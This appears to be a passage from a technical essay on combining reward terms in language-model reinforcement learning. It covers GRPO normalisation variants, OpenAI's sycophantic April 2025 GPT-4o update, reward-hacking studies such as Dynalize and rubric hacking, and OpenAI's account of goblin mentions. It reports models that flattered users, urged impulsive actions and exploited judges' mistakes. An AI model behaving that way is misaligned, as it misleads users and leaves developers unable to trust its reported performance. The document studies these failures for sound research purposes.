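GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scales every reward term by the same factor within a group, so it does not change how the answers rank. It does change the terms' strength relative to anything outside the sum, such as the KL penalty. If a developer adds three independent terms with the same variance as the original one, the original term's effect is halved while the KL penalty keeps its strength. The added terms can also shift emphasis between prompts, because the original term keeps its full strength on prompts where the new terms do not vary.

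Li and Shi write the same formula for an outcome reward O plus a term Φ for how the agent went about the task, with weight β:

Var(O + βΦ) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, Var(O) and the covariance are both zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the process term's weight, β, so the process term supplies the whole advantage however small β is. DeepSeek-R1's language reward could gain influence this way on questions the model had mastered. Li and Shi report that general measures of good process, such as reading a file before changing it, tend to limit the agent's performance when training keeps optimizing for them after the agent has mastered the task.

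The sharing is uneven when terms are on different scales. Hu and colleagues give an example with four answers and three rewards. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the third's variance makes up 91.1 per cent of the total. Going by their figures, a typical difference in the first reward moves the advantage by about 0.11, compared with about 0.95 for the third.

The paper's method, CorrGRPO, replaces each covariance in the divisor with a correlation, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, and every advantage in the group grows by about 70 per cent. But CorrGRPO leaves the rewards in the numerator unchanged, so the third reward still counts about nine times as much as the first. The method therefore changes how strongly a whole group of answers influences training, but training still favours the same answers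 within the group. It also makes training sensitive to the overall scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward doubles every advantage.

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with a seven-part reward. A program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests, so a syntax error forfeits the points for all four, a total of 0.95. A program that runs but fails a test forfeits 0.6. With a seven-billion-parameter model, CorrGRPO solved 24.1 per cent of 228 test problems and GRPO solved 15.8 per cent, a difference of 19 problems. The results table does not report variation between training runs. Averaged over four programming benchmarks, the gain over GRPO ranged from 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points across model sizes.

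### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu and colleagues identify another problem with adding rewards before normalising them. Suppose a model writes two answers to a question, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. In one group the answers score 0 and 1, and in another they score 0 and 2 because the better answer meets both requirements. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, because the gap between the scores and their standard deviation are both twice as large in the second group.

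The GDPO method normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The first group's advantages stay at −0.71 and +0.71, and the second group's become −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then divides all advantages by their standard deviation over the whole training batch, so that they do not grow as developers add rewards. This division scales every group by the same factor, so the second group's advantages remain twice as large as the first's.

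One of the paper's other examples does not work as described. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so all three total 1 and GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages. It does for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when GDPO adds them with equal weights.

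Separate normalisation also discards information that a designer may have wanted to keep, namely how large the differences on each reward were. Take four answers scored for correctness and for the share of words in the right language, with both weights at 1. The advantages below use the population standard deviation, and the last column leaves out GDPO's division over the batch:

| Answer | Correctness | Language | GRPO | GDPO |
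|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the right language | 1 | 1.00 | +1.02 | +2 |
| Correct, 2% in another language | 1 | 0.98 | +0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong, all in the right language | 0 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2% in another language | 0 | 0.98 | −1.02 | −2 |

Under GDPO, a correct answer with a few foreign words gets the same advantage as a wrong answer without them. A designer can prevent this by giving language a much smaller weight, but because GDPO applies that weight to a normalised score, a weight tuned for GRPO will not have the same effect.

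GDPO mostly helps, by amounts that vary with the task. Liu and colleagues tested it on tool use, averaging five runs of a small model. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also tried the simpler remedy of not dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy stayed near GRPO's level, but none of the outputs were correctly formatted.

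A small model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME problems before training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. GDPO therefore avoided most of the loss from the length reward, while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 per cent. The larger model did best with GDPO and the length point restricted to correct answers, scoring 57.7 per cent, up from 55.4 before training. Changing the objective and changing the algorithm each helped, and combining them helped most.

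Liu and colleagues also tested directly what happens to existing terms when a developer adds another. They trained a model to write programs, with one reward for the share of tests passed and another for brevity, and then repeated the training with a third reward for programs that run without errors. Errors fell on all four benchmarks under both algorithms. The effects on the two original goals, in per cent, were mixed:

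| Benchmark | Overlong answers, GRPO | Overlong answers, GDPO | Tests passed, GRPO | Tests passed, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 5.2 → 11.2 | 5.0 → 8.5 | 67.2 → 68.1 | 68.3 → 67.8 |
| CodeContests | 14.2 → 19.3 | 14.3 → 15.8 | 63.2 → 65.6 | 65.8 → 65.6 |
| Codeforces | 18.1 → 16.9 | 18.4 → 13.6 | 68.1 → 69.5 | 71.2 → 69.4 |
| Taco | 11.8 → 14.7 | 10.8 → 10.6 | 45.1 → 44.4 | 48.4 → 45.1 |

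On Apps, the share of overlong answers more than doubled under GRPO, although the length reward had not changed. Under GDPO, the programs passed fewer tests on every benchmark. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the table doesn't show variation between training runs. GDPO also still divides a fixed amount of advantage among the rewards. If its n normalised rewards are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √n, so dividing by the batch standard deviation scales each reward's contribution to 1/√n. Liu and colleagues keep this division because training sometimes failed to converge without it.

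Other groups have found smaller gains from GDPO. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries and repeated the training several times. One model's average accuracy was 65.4 per cent with GRPO and 67.3 per cent with GDPO, a difference about as large as the spread between runs. A larger model's was 70.9 per cent with GRPO and 71.5 per cent with GDPO. The gains in instruction following were 0.3 points or less. In Hu and colleagues' programming tests, GDPO and GRPO performed about equally at three of the four model sizes.

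Zhai and colleagues identify a loss of information that GDPO does not address. Suppose a query has the right format and runs, but selects the wrong column. It receives two positive rewards and one negative reward, and the algorithm gives their sum to every token. If the sum is positive, training makes the wrong column more likely. Their method has the model process its own answer again with and without the information that one checker uses, such as the reference query. Tokens whose predictions change most with that information receive a larger share of that reward's advantage. The method raised the averages for database queries to 68.6 and 73.2 per cent.

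Normalising rewards separately can correct a mismatch in scale without fixing the rewards themselves. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without answer keys, rewarding them for agreement among several sampled answers and for confidence in the words they generated. When the researchers added the two rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates, leaving the agreement reward with almost no effect. Normalising them separately balanced their influence, but training still deteriorated at around step 240. Both rewards favour a policy that becomes more and more certain, whether or not it is right, and the researchers needed another penalty to slow this.

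Verma also tried normalising his five terms separately, in four versions of a method he called GDPO, which he distinguishes from NVIDIA's GDPO. None did better than the gated sum. This is weak evidence against normalising terms separately, because one run crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma thinks his terms were too closely related to normalise separately, and that the gate had already solved the problem. He also reports that the correctness signal was diluted in the last version, which could happen if normalisation raises minor conduct terms to the same scale as F1.

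Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO still makes conflicting goals compete within one update. Their method, PRISM, uses a single network with a different learned prefix for each reward, so that it acts as several policies. Another policy learns what a bad answer looks like under any of the rewards. When the system writes, it adds up the reward policies' scores for each possible next word and subtracts the bad-answer policy's score. Users can change the weights on these scores without retraining, but someone still has to choose them. The method also needs memory and computation for every policy.

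Liang and colleagues report gains of 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points over the best alternative for three models on science questions. The 17.8-point gain comes mainly from format, since accuracy rose by only a few points. The 8.0-point gain seems to result from an arithmetic error. One of the averages used to calculate it does not match its three components, and recalculating that average as in the other rows reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

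### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. In *expanding on sycophancy*, its second post on the episode, the company acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down often means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

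Adding a term can dilute the primary signal even if no one lowers that signal's weight. In an invented example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users rate the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the users' ratings are added with a weight of 1, the candid answer's lead shrinks to 0.5. With a weight of 3, the flattering answer leads by 0.5.

If the ratings varied on a larger scale than the primary reward, normalising them separately could have reduced their influence, but it would not have changed which answer was rated higher. With enough weight on the ratings, a flattering answer would still have earned the higher total reward. The remedy therefore had to change the objective, through a lower weight on the ratings, a different signal or a direct measure of sycophancy.

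The ratings may not have been the only cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI had some evidence that memory can worsen sycophancy, but not that it does so broadly.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The comparison test also relied on users' immediate reactions, so it could share the new reward's bias. In its first post, on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's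 use of ChatGPT changes over time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The primary reward had been suppressing sycophancy, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it, so the company had no test to show when the reward stopped suppressing it.

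## Penalties added and retired automatically during training

OpenAI noticed the flattery only after releasing the model, and its staff corrected it by hand. A program can also look for such faults during training, penalize the ones it finds, and drop each penalty once the fault seems to have gone. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, called Dynalize. It records when each penalty enters and leaves the reward, which developers rarely publish for terms they write themselves.

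Four of the five researchers work at the health-technology company Sword Health. They trained a language model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. In both, a learned reward model supplies the main score:

R = r − 0.5 · n

Here r is the reward model's score and n is the number of current penalties the output triggers. Both reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a lead of half a point means about a 62 per cent chance of being preferred. One penalty can therefore cancel a mild preference, but a fault that adds more than half a point to the reward model's score still raises the total reward. Dynalize subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a penalty doesn't gain influence on prompts where little else varies.

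### How a penalty enters and leaves

Each training step uses 512 outputs, 16 for each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 of these outputs, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. Labels show which outputs the reward model scored above the average for their prompt. The proposer looks for faults in these higher-scoring outputs, since the reward model already discourages faults in the others. It describes each fault in a sentence or two that a judge can check on a single output, and must find examples of it under at least two prompts.

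The program then compares each candidate with the current penalties and discards it if they already cover the same behaviour, because overlapping penalties would punish one fault twice. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every output against the whole list in a single call, which comes to about 100,000 calls over 200 training steps. The proposer runs in the background, so training does not wait for it.

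A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled output in a step triggers it. The paper does not make clear whether the sampled outputs are the 32 the proposer reads or all 512.

### Results late in training

Baldo and colleagues tested the counsellor on MindEval, in which one language model plays the patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. They scored stories out of 100 using EQ-Bench Creative Writing. The late figures are averages over steps 150 to 200.

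| Training reward | MindEval, best | MindEval, late | EQ-Bench, best | EQ-Bench, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Late in training, the reward model's score was higher than under Dynalize on both tasks, although the replies and stories scored worse on the benchmarks. The same thing happened when the counsellor wrote up to four replies in a simulated conversation and the reward model could see the counsellor's earlier replies.

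Much of Dynalize's advantage comes from avoiding this late decline. Stopping the penalty-free run at its best point would have closed about two thirds of the late gap on MindEval and three fifths on EQ-Bench. But the developers would have needed the benchmarks to know when to stop, because the decline didn't show in the reward. Dynalize's scores also fell from their peaks, but by less.

About half of the MindEval gain comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. That score was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them, while the other four were 0.19 to 0.35 higher with penalties. Most of the penalties target formulaic writing, so the results are better evidence of less formulaic replies than of better counselling.

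Language models produced all these ratings. The main judge, GLM 5.2, was also the proposer and played the patient, but two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps late in training that were at least as large. Three of the researchers had also helped create MindEval. Outsiders cannot repeat the counselling experiment exactly because its conversations and reward model are private, though the creative-writing experiment used public ones. Each run trained on a single task, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on the mixture of tasks a general assistant learns.

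### Which penalties stayed

In counselling, Dynalize added 20 penalties between steps 5 and 187. Three of the most common faults were crediting patients with insights they had not expressed, asking several questions at once, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". These faults became much rarer once penalized but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed to the end. Five penalties added between steps 152 and 182 were for rarer faults, including overuse of dashes and needless reassurance that an exercise would not be a burden. Those faults disappeared within a few steps, and Dynalize retired the penalties. The list tends to grow because Dynalize keeps the penalties for persistent faults while adding others.

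Dynalize can penalize a fault only after it has begun to spread. Without penalties, the share of replies opening with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered these openings.

At the end of training, more than 90 per cent of the replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 faults. They averaged more than four faults each, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. The same judge applied the penalties during training and counted the faults afterwards, so the count would miss any fault that the policy had learned to produce in a form the judge does not detect.

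In creative writing, Dynalize found 15 penalties and reintroduced one of them, for excessive length. The penalty added at step 25 covered stories well over 2,000 words with extra scenes or epilogues. When Dynalize added it again at step 45, the revised description covered stories over 2,500 words that continued past their natural ending.

Counting only reintroductions probably understates how often faults return. At step 162 of the counselling run, Dynalize added a penalty for explaining at length why a technique works, then retired it within a few steps. At step 177 it added another for explaining why a technique works before suggesting it. Penalties from steps 25, 57 and 102 had already targeted similar lectures. If an earlier penalty was no longer on the list, the fault had returned and been penalised under a new name. If it was still on the list, the duplicate check had missed the overlap,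 and a response could lose half a point several times for the same lecture.

### When an idle penalty is still needed

A penalty may go untriggered because it is working. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 points to any reply that opens with "Okay", and a penalty subtracts 0.5. Such a reply loses 0.2 points overall, so the policy learns to avoid it. Once no reply in a group opens that way, the penalty affects no advantages, and retiring it has no immediate effect. But the reward model still adds 0.3 points for "Okay", so the next time the policy opens a reply that way, training reinforces the habit until the proposer detects it again.

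How soon this could happen depends on the sampling. The table's figures are calculated assuming that outputs are independent and that Dynalize uses the proposer's 32 outputs to decide whether to retire a penalty.

| Share of outputs with the fault | Chance that the sample has no example | Chance that it has examples from at least two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 4% |
| 2% | 52% | 13% |
| 5% | 19% | 47% |
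| 10% | 3% | 84% |

If a fault appears in 2 per cent of outputs, each check would have about a 52 per cent chance of retiring its penalty, but only a 13 per cent chance of giving the proposer enough evidence to restore it. The proposer would also have to recognize the fault. Requiring four clean samples in a row before retiring a penalty would cut the chance of retirement to about 8 per cent. If Dynalize instead checks all 512 outputs, it would almost never retire a penalty for a fault this common.

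Baldo and colleagues did not include a run that kept every penalty, so their results do not show whether retiring penalties helped or harmed the policy. Keeping idle penalties would take little extra computation, since the judge already checks the whole list in one call, but a long list might make its verdicts less reliable. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases and observe when a policy begins to exploit them. Researchers could run a controlled test of retirement by penalizing one of those biases, retiring the penalty and measuring how long the policy takes to exploit the bias again.

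A reward term can also become necessary again after people switch it off. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) turned off a citation reward after step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to improve results. They restored it at step 3,350 after citations got worse.

### Retraining the reward model on the faults

A list of faults can also guide the creation of new training data. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 comparisons from counselling replies generated during training. The preferred reply in each pair triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. The rejected reply, to the same prompt, triggered at least one penalty. The researchers added these pairs to about 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

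The new reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 for the old one. When the researchers trained a policy on the new reward model alone, hacking returned, as MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. They also ran Dynalize with the new reward model, and it found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set.

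Some of the old faults survived. Both lists include a penalty called "Stacked multi-part questions", and both penalize repeating the patient's words back and lecturing on clinical reasons. The new list also penalizes replies that are too short, such as ending a conversation with only "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted needless words, so the new comparisons may have taught the reward model to favour brevity too strongly.

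In the experiment, one round of corrective data did not stop the policy from hacking the reward, but it may still have reduced the faults it targeted. Overall test accuracy is a poor measure of that reduction, because a reward model could stop favouring all 20 faults and still score about the same if few test comparisons depended on them. The researchers could have measured it by keeping some of the new pairs out of training and counting how often each reward model preferred the faulty reply.

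The way the pairs were built may also have limited the benefit. A language model decided which replies were faulty, whereas clinical psychologists had made the judgements behind the original data. The preferred replies were ones that the old reward model already scored highly, so they could preserve any of its biases that were not on the list.

Repeated rounds of retraining might do better, but Baldo and colleagues did not test whether several rounds would eventually leave fewer faults. Dynalize also faced a succession of faults, since it needed new penalties until late in training. It could address them in the same run, while correcting them through data means collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model and usually training the policy again.

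### Hacking a rubric

A rubric makes the criteria explicit, but a policy can still exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two problems by training models on medical and science questions with a weaker or a stronger judge. At regular intervals, they had three more capable models check the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit.

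With the weaker judge on medical questions, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. Typical errors included giving full credit to answers that met only half of a criterion and accepting answers that were on topic but did not make the required claim. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

It did not solve the problem of missing criteria. The three models preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they compared medical answers using the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they compared overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less factually correct.

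In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Writers can list what a good answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues found both this imbalance and a decline in quality, but did not test whether the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest adding specific negative criteria as a next step. Their evidence comes from one training run per setup, judged by language models.

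### Changing the criteria during training

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. DR Tulu, an openly released model that searches the web and writes reports with citations, uses criteria written both before and during its training. Before training, a language model searches for information on each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. Each time the question comes up in training, a language model compares eight of the policy's answers and can write more criteria. Some of these reward useful information that the existing criteria miss, and others penalize faults such as copying retrieved text word for word.

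After scoring the answers, the program drops any added criterion on which all eight received the same score. It ranks the rest by standard deviation and keeps at most five. This is a sensible way to save on judge calls, because the dropped criteria have no effect on the answers' advantages. But it drops a penalty both when no answer commits the fault and when every answer does. Dynalize would keep the penalty in the second case.

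The ranking also favours criteria that divide the answers evenly. If each answer either passes or fails, a criterion that splits eight answers four to four has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that fails a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.33. A criterion about a common matter of style can therefore displace one that catches a rare but serious error.

Shao and colleagues compared this method with training on the initial criteria alone, which gave average performance up to two points lower on three benchmarks. The gap widened as training went on. In a small demonstration with one question, a policy that was asked for a literature survey began to include Python code. The system wrote a criterion against irrelevant code, and the behaviour became less common. These results support adding criteria during training, but they do not separately test the rule for dropping them.

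*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes criteria temporarily and at random. At each training step, the program leaves out a fraction of a prompt's criteria, usually 30 or 50 per cent, and scores every answer to that prompt on the rest. The next step uses a new random selection, so the method needs no rule for when to retire a criterion.

Randomly removing criteria leaves the relative advantages the same on average before normalisation, but makes them vary more from step to step. They vary most when an answer's lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of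 tricks that satisfy only one criterion, though they present this as an intuition.

A stronger judge that took no part in training scored the quality of the answers. For an eight-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions. Peak scores hardly changed, so the benefit was mainly a smaller decline afterwards. Science scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 with all criteria kept. These results come from one run per condition.

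Overlapping criteria weaken the method, because a duplicate can keep rewarding a behaviour after the program drops the original. If the program independently drops each of two copies 50 per cent of the time, it drops both only 25 per cent of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the stronger judge's scores on both subjects at every model size tested.

Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which answers differ most. On medical questions it scored 27.0, compared with 28.2 for an unchanged rubric. They suspect the method puts extra pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu's ranking also favours criteria on which answers differ most, but DR Tulu keeps writing new criteria, which could offset the harm.

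Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If 90 per cent of a rubric's weight rewards responses for including things, a random half of its criteria will, on average, have about the same imbalance.

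## Whether people remove reward terms they have added

Dynalize automatically removes a penalty once it no longer detects the fault, but when people manage the reward, someone has to decide to remove a term. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes one such decision in unusual detail, from the first complaints to what happened after the removal.

### The goblin reward

ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the assistant, such as "Nerdy". The system prompt for "Nerdy" called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who could discuss weighty subjects without taking itself too seriously. OpenAI used a reward signal to encourage this style in training, but the signal also unintentionally rewarded answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

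OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's growing use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but these increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

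The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the Nerdy personality. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its playful system prompt could explain part of this. To find out whether training was also responsible, OpenAI compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher.

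OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without the prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if the rate doubled from 2 to 4 per cent with the prompt, it might double from 0.02 to 0.04 per cent without it.

OpenAI describes a loop that can spread such a habit. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces the tic more often during training. Developers then reuse some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this makes the model more likely to produce the tic. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation also revealed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

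### After the reward had gone

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Such a filter needs some care, since most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 nevertheless mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause. Removing a reward ends its effect on further training, but does not change what a model has already learned or the examples that earlier models wrote. OpenAI's account does not include a test of a model trained entirely without the reward and the affected examples, so the habit might well disappear once both are gone.

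Prompts, like reward functions, can accumulate corrections. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. It bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The ban covers much more than the two words OpenAI had checked in its audit of the reward. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, it appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions for GPT-5.5 and is absent from the instructions for earlier models. The same instructions tell GPT-5.5 not to use emojis or em dashes unless asked, and not to run certain destructive commands unless the user clearly wants them.

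The instruction had no effect outside Codex. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that LMArena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models, also found that GPT-5.5 used more creature words when it had no instruction against them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI had explained the cause, collects outsiders' guesses, including that a few human raters had been fond of goblins. Its author spent about an hour with several GPT models and could not get them to mention goblins in simple one-turn chats. That was a small, informal test, but a developer who used only such chats to check whether removing a reward term had worked could easily have thought the habit was gone.

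Andy Berman, chief executive of Runlayer, criticised OpenAI's fix on X, describing it as a system prompt with the instruction "never talk about goblins" (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT*). He left out that OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the data, but his description is fair for what Codex users got with GPT-5.5, because the prompt suppressed a habit the model still had.

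The instruction is at least easy to remove. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and starts Codex with the rest. A user can see the difference in the next few answers, whereas a developer who wants to know what a reward term does has to train a model without it.

### How often developers remove terms

Developers have removed other terms. Z.ai dropped the KL penalty from GLM-5's reasoning training, as Mistral did for Magistral, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that had added users' ratings to the reward. In these cases the developers acted because they wanted faster improvement, or because the model had started flattering people or talking about goblins. Developers have less reason to review a term that causes no obvious trouble.

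Neither these accounts nor DeepSeek's series of reports follows a single production objective term by term over several years, so the claim that developers rarely remove terms is based on indirect evidence. Removals may be much more common than published objectives suggest.

The first piece of indirect evidence is that it's hard to decide whether to remove a term. Suppose the chat assistant's length penalty has been in place for two years, and the company has since replaced its checker, which rewarded any mention of the right fact, with a judge that marks down answers listing six possibilities. The penalty may now do nothing except discourage useful warnings, or it may still prevent padding on questions that the judge handles badly. The formula doesn't show why someone added the penalty, and the person who knew may have left, so the company has to train without it to find out whether it's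 still needed.

One such run may not settle the matter, because training results vary by chance. Suppose the assistant's success rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and removing the penalty would raise it by 0.5 points. If the company trains k models with the penalty and k without it, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2/k) percentage points

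For a gain of 0.5 points to be twice the standard error, k has to be 32, which means 64 training runs. Hardly anyone would pay for 64 runs to delete one term. Users will also complain if the padding returns, but they are unlikely to notice a 0.5-point gain in accuracy. Keeping the term can therefore be sensible each time, even if the objective ends up with many terms that nobody needs.

A short test can also make a useful reward term look unnecessary. Shao and colleagues turned off DR Tulu's citation reward and didn't restore it until 2,700 steps later. If they had stopped training soon after turning it off, the reward might have looked unnecessary.

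### Overlooking subtraction

Some reward terms may stay because nobody thinks of removing them. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) investigated whether people trying to improve an object, idea or situation are as likely to consider removing something as adding something. They started from the observation that people usually consider only a few promising ideas, because searching every possibility would take too much effort.

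In eight experiments, Adams and colleagues found that participants were less likely to identify a useful subtraction under any of three conditions:

- The task did not prompt them to consider subtraction.
- They had only one opportunity, instead of several, to notice the shortcomings of looking for things to add.
- They were under a heavier mental load.

People might prefer adding because they consider subtractions and reject them, or because subtractions never occur to them. The Week's *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021) reports that the researchers concentrated on the second possibility and suggest that ideas for adding come to mind quickly while ideas for subtracting take more effort. A reminder can help someone who has overlooked an option, but is unlikely to persuade someone who has already considered and rejected it.

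Adams and colleagues did not study reward design, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to it. Designers who train small policies get many chances to see that another penalty has not helped, which should make them more likely to think of removing one. Developers of large models get far fewer chances. They may also have kept a term because they decided that testing its removal would cost too much, not because they overlooked the option.

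*Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary published in *Nature*, predicts exceptions to the bias toward adding. Subtracting can be easier to think of because it doesn't require imagining something new. When people imagine how events could have gone differently, they also tend to undo something they did more often than they add something they failed to do. If this holds for reward design, a developer who sees a new fault will more readily think of removing a term they added last week than one that came with someone else's reward function years ago.

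### Corrections that depend on other corrections

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of technical debt in 1992 to describe the long-term costs of moving quickly in software engineering. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) applies it to machine learning systems, which it describes as fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. The paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how common the problems it describes are. Its examples come mostly from prediction systems, so applying them to reward functions is an analogy, though a close one in several places.

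Sculley and colleagues describe a problem called the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. This is quick, but the second model depends on the first. If the team adds further corrections on top, it can reach what they call an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

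The same problem can arise with a reward model and a length penalty. Suppose a reward model scores padded answers 0.3 points too high, and the company adds a penalty that subtracts 0.3 points for the same padding. Later it retrains the reward model and removes the bias. The table gives the remaining error in the reward for a padded answer.

| Reward model | With the length penalty | Without the length penalty |
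|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +0.3 |
| Retrained | −0.3 | 0 |

Improving the reward model alone makes the total reward less accurate, and so does removing the penalty alone. If one team maintains the reward model and another the penalties, each could try its own change, get worse answers and undo it. The company needs to make both changes together, which it will do only if someone knows that the penalty offsets the reward model's bias.

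Sculley and colleagues recommend either training the original model to learn the correction directly or accepting the extra work of a separate model for the new problem. For a reward model, the first remedy means retraining it on the fault. Baldo and colleagues tried this with their list of penalties, and their policy still exploited the new reward model.

Sculley and colleagues also describe four ways in which a prediction system acquires features, meaning inputs, that contribute little. Each has a possible counterpart in a reward function:

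| Kind of feature | How it gets into a prediction system | Possible counterpart in a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | Newer features make it redundant, and nobody notices | A length penalty stays after a new judge has started to penalize padding |
| Bundled | A team tests several features together and adds them all | A designer adds four terms for conduct at once, though two would have been enough |
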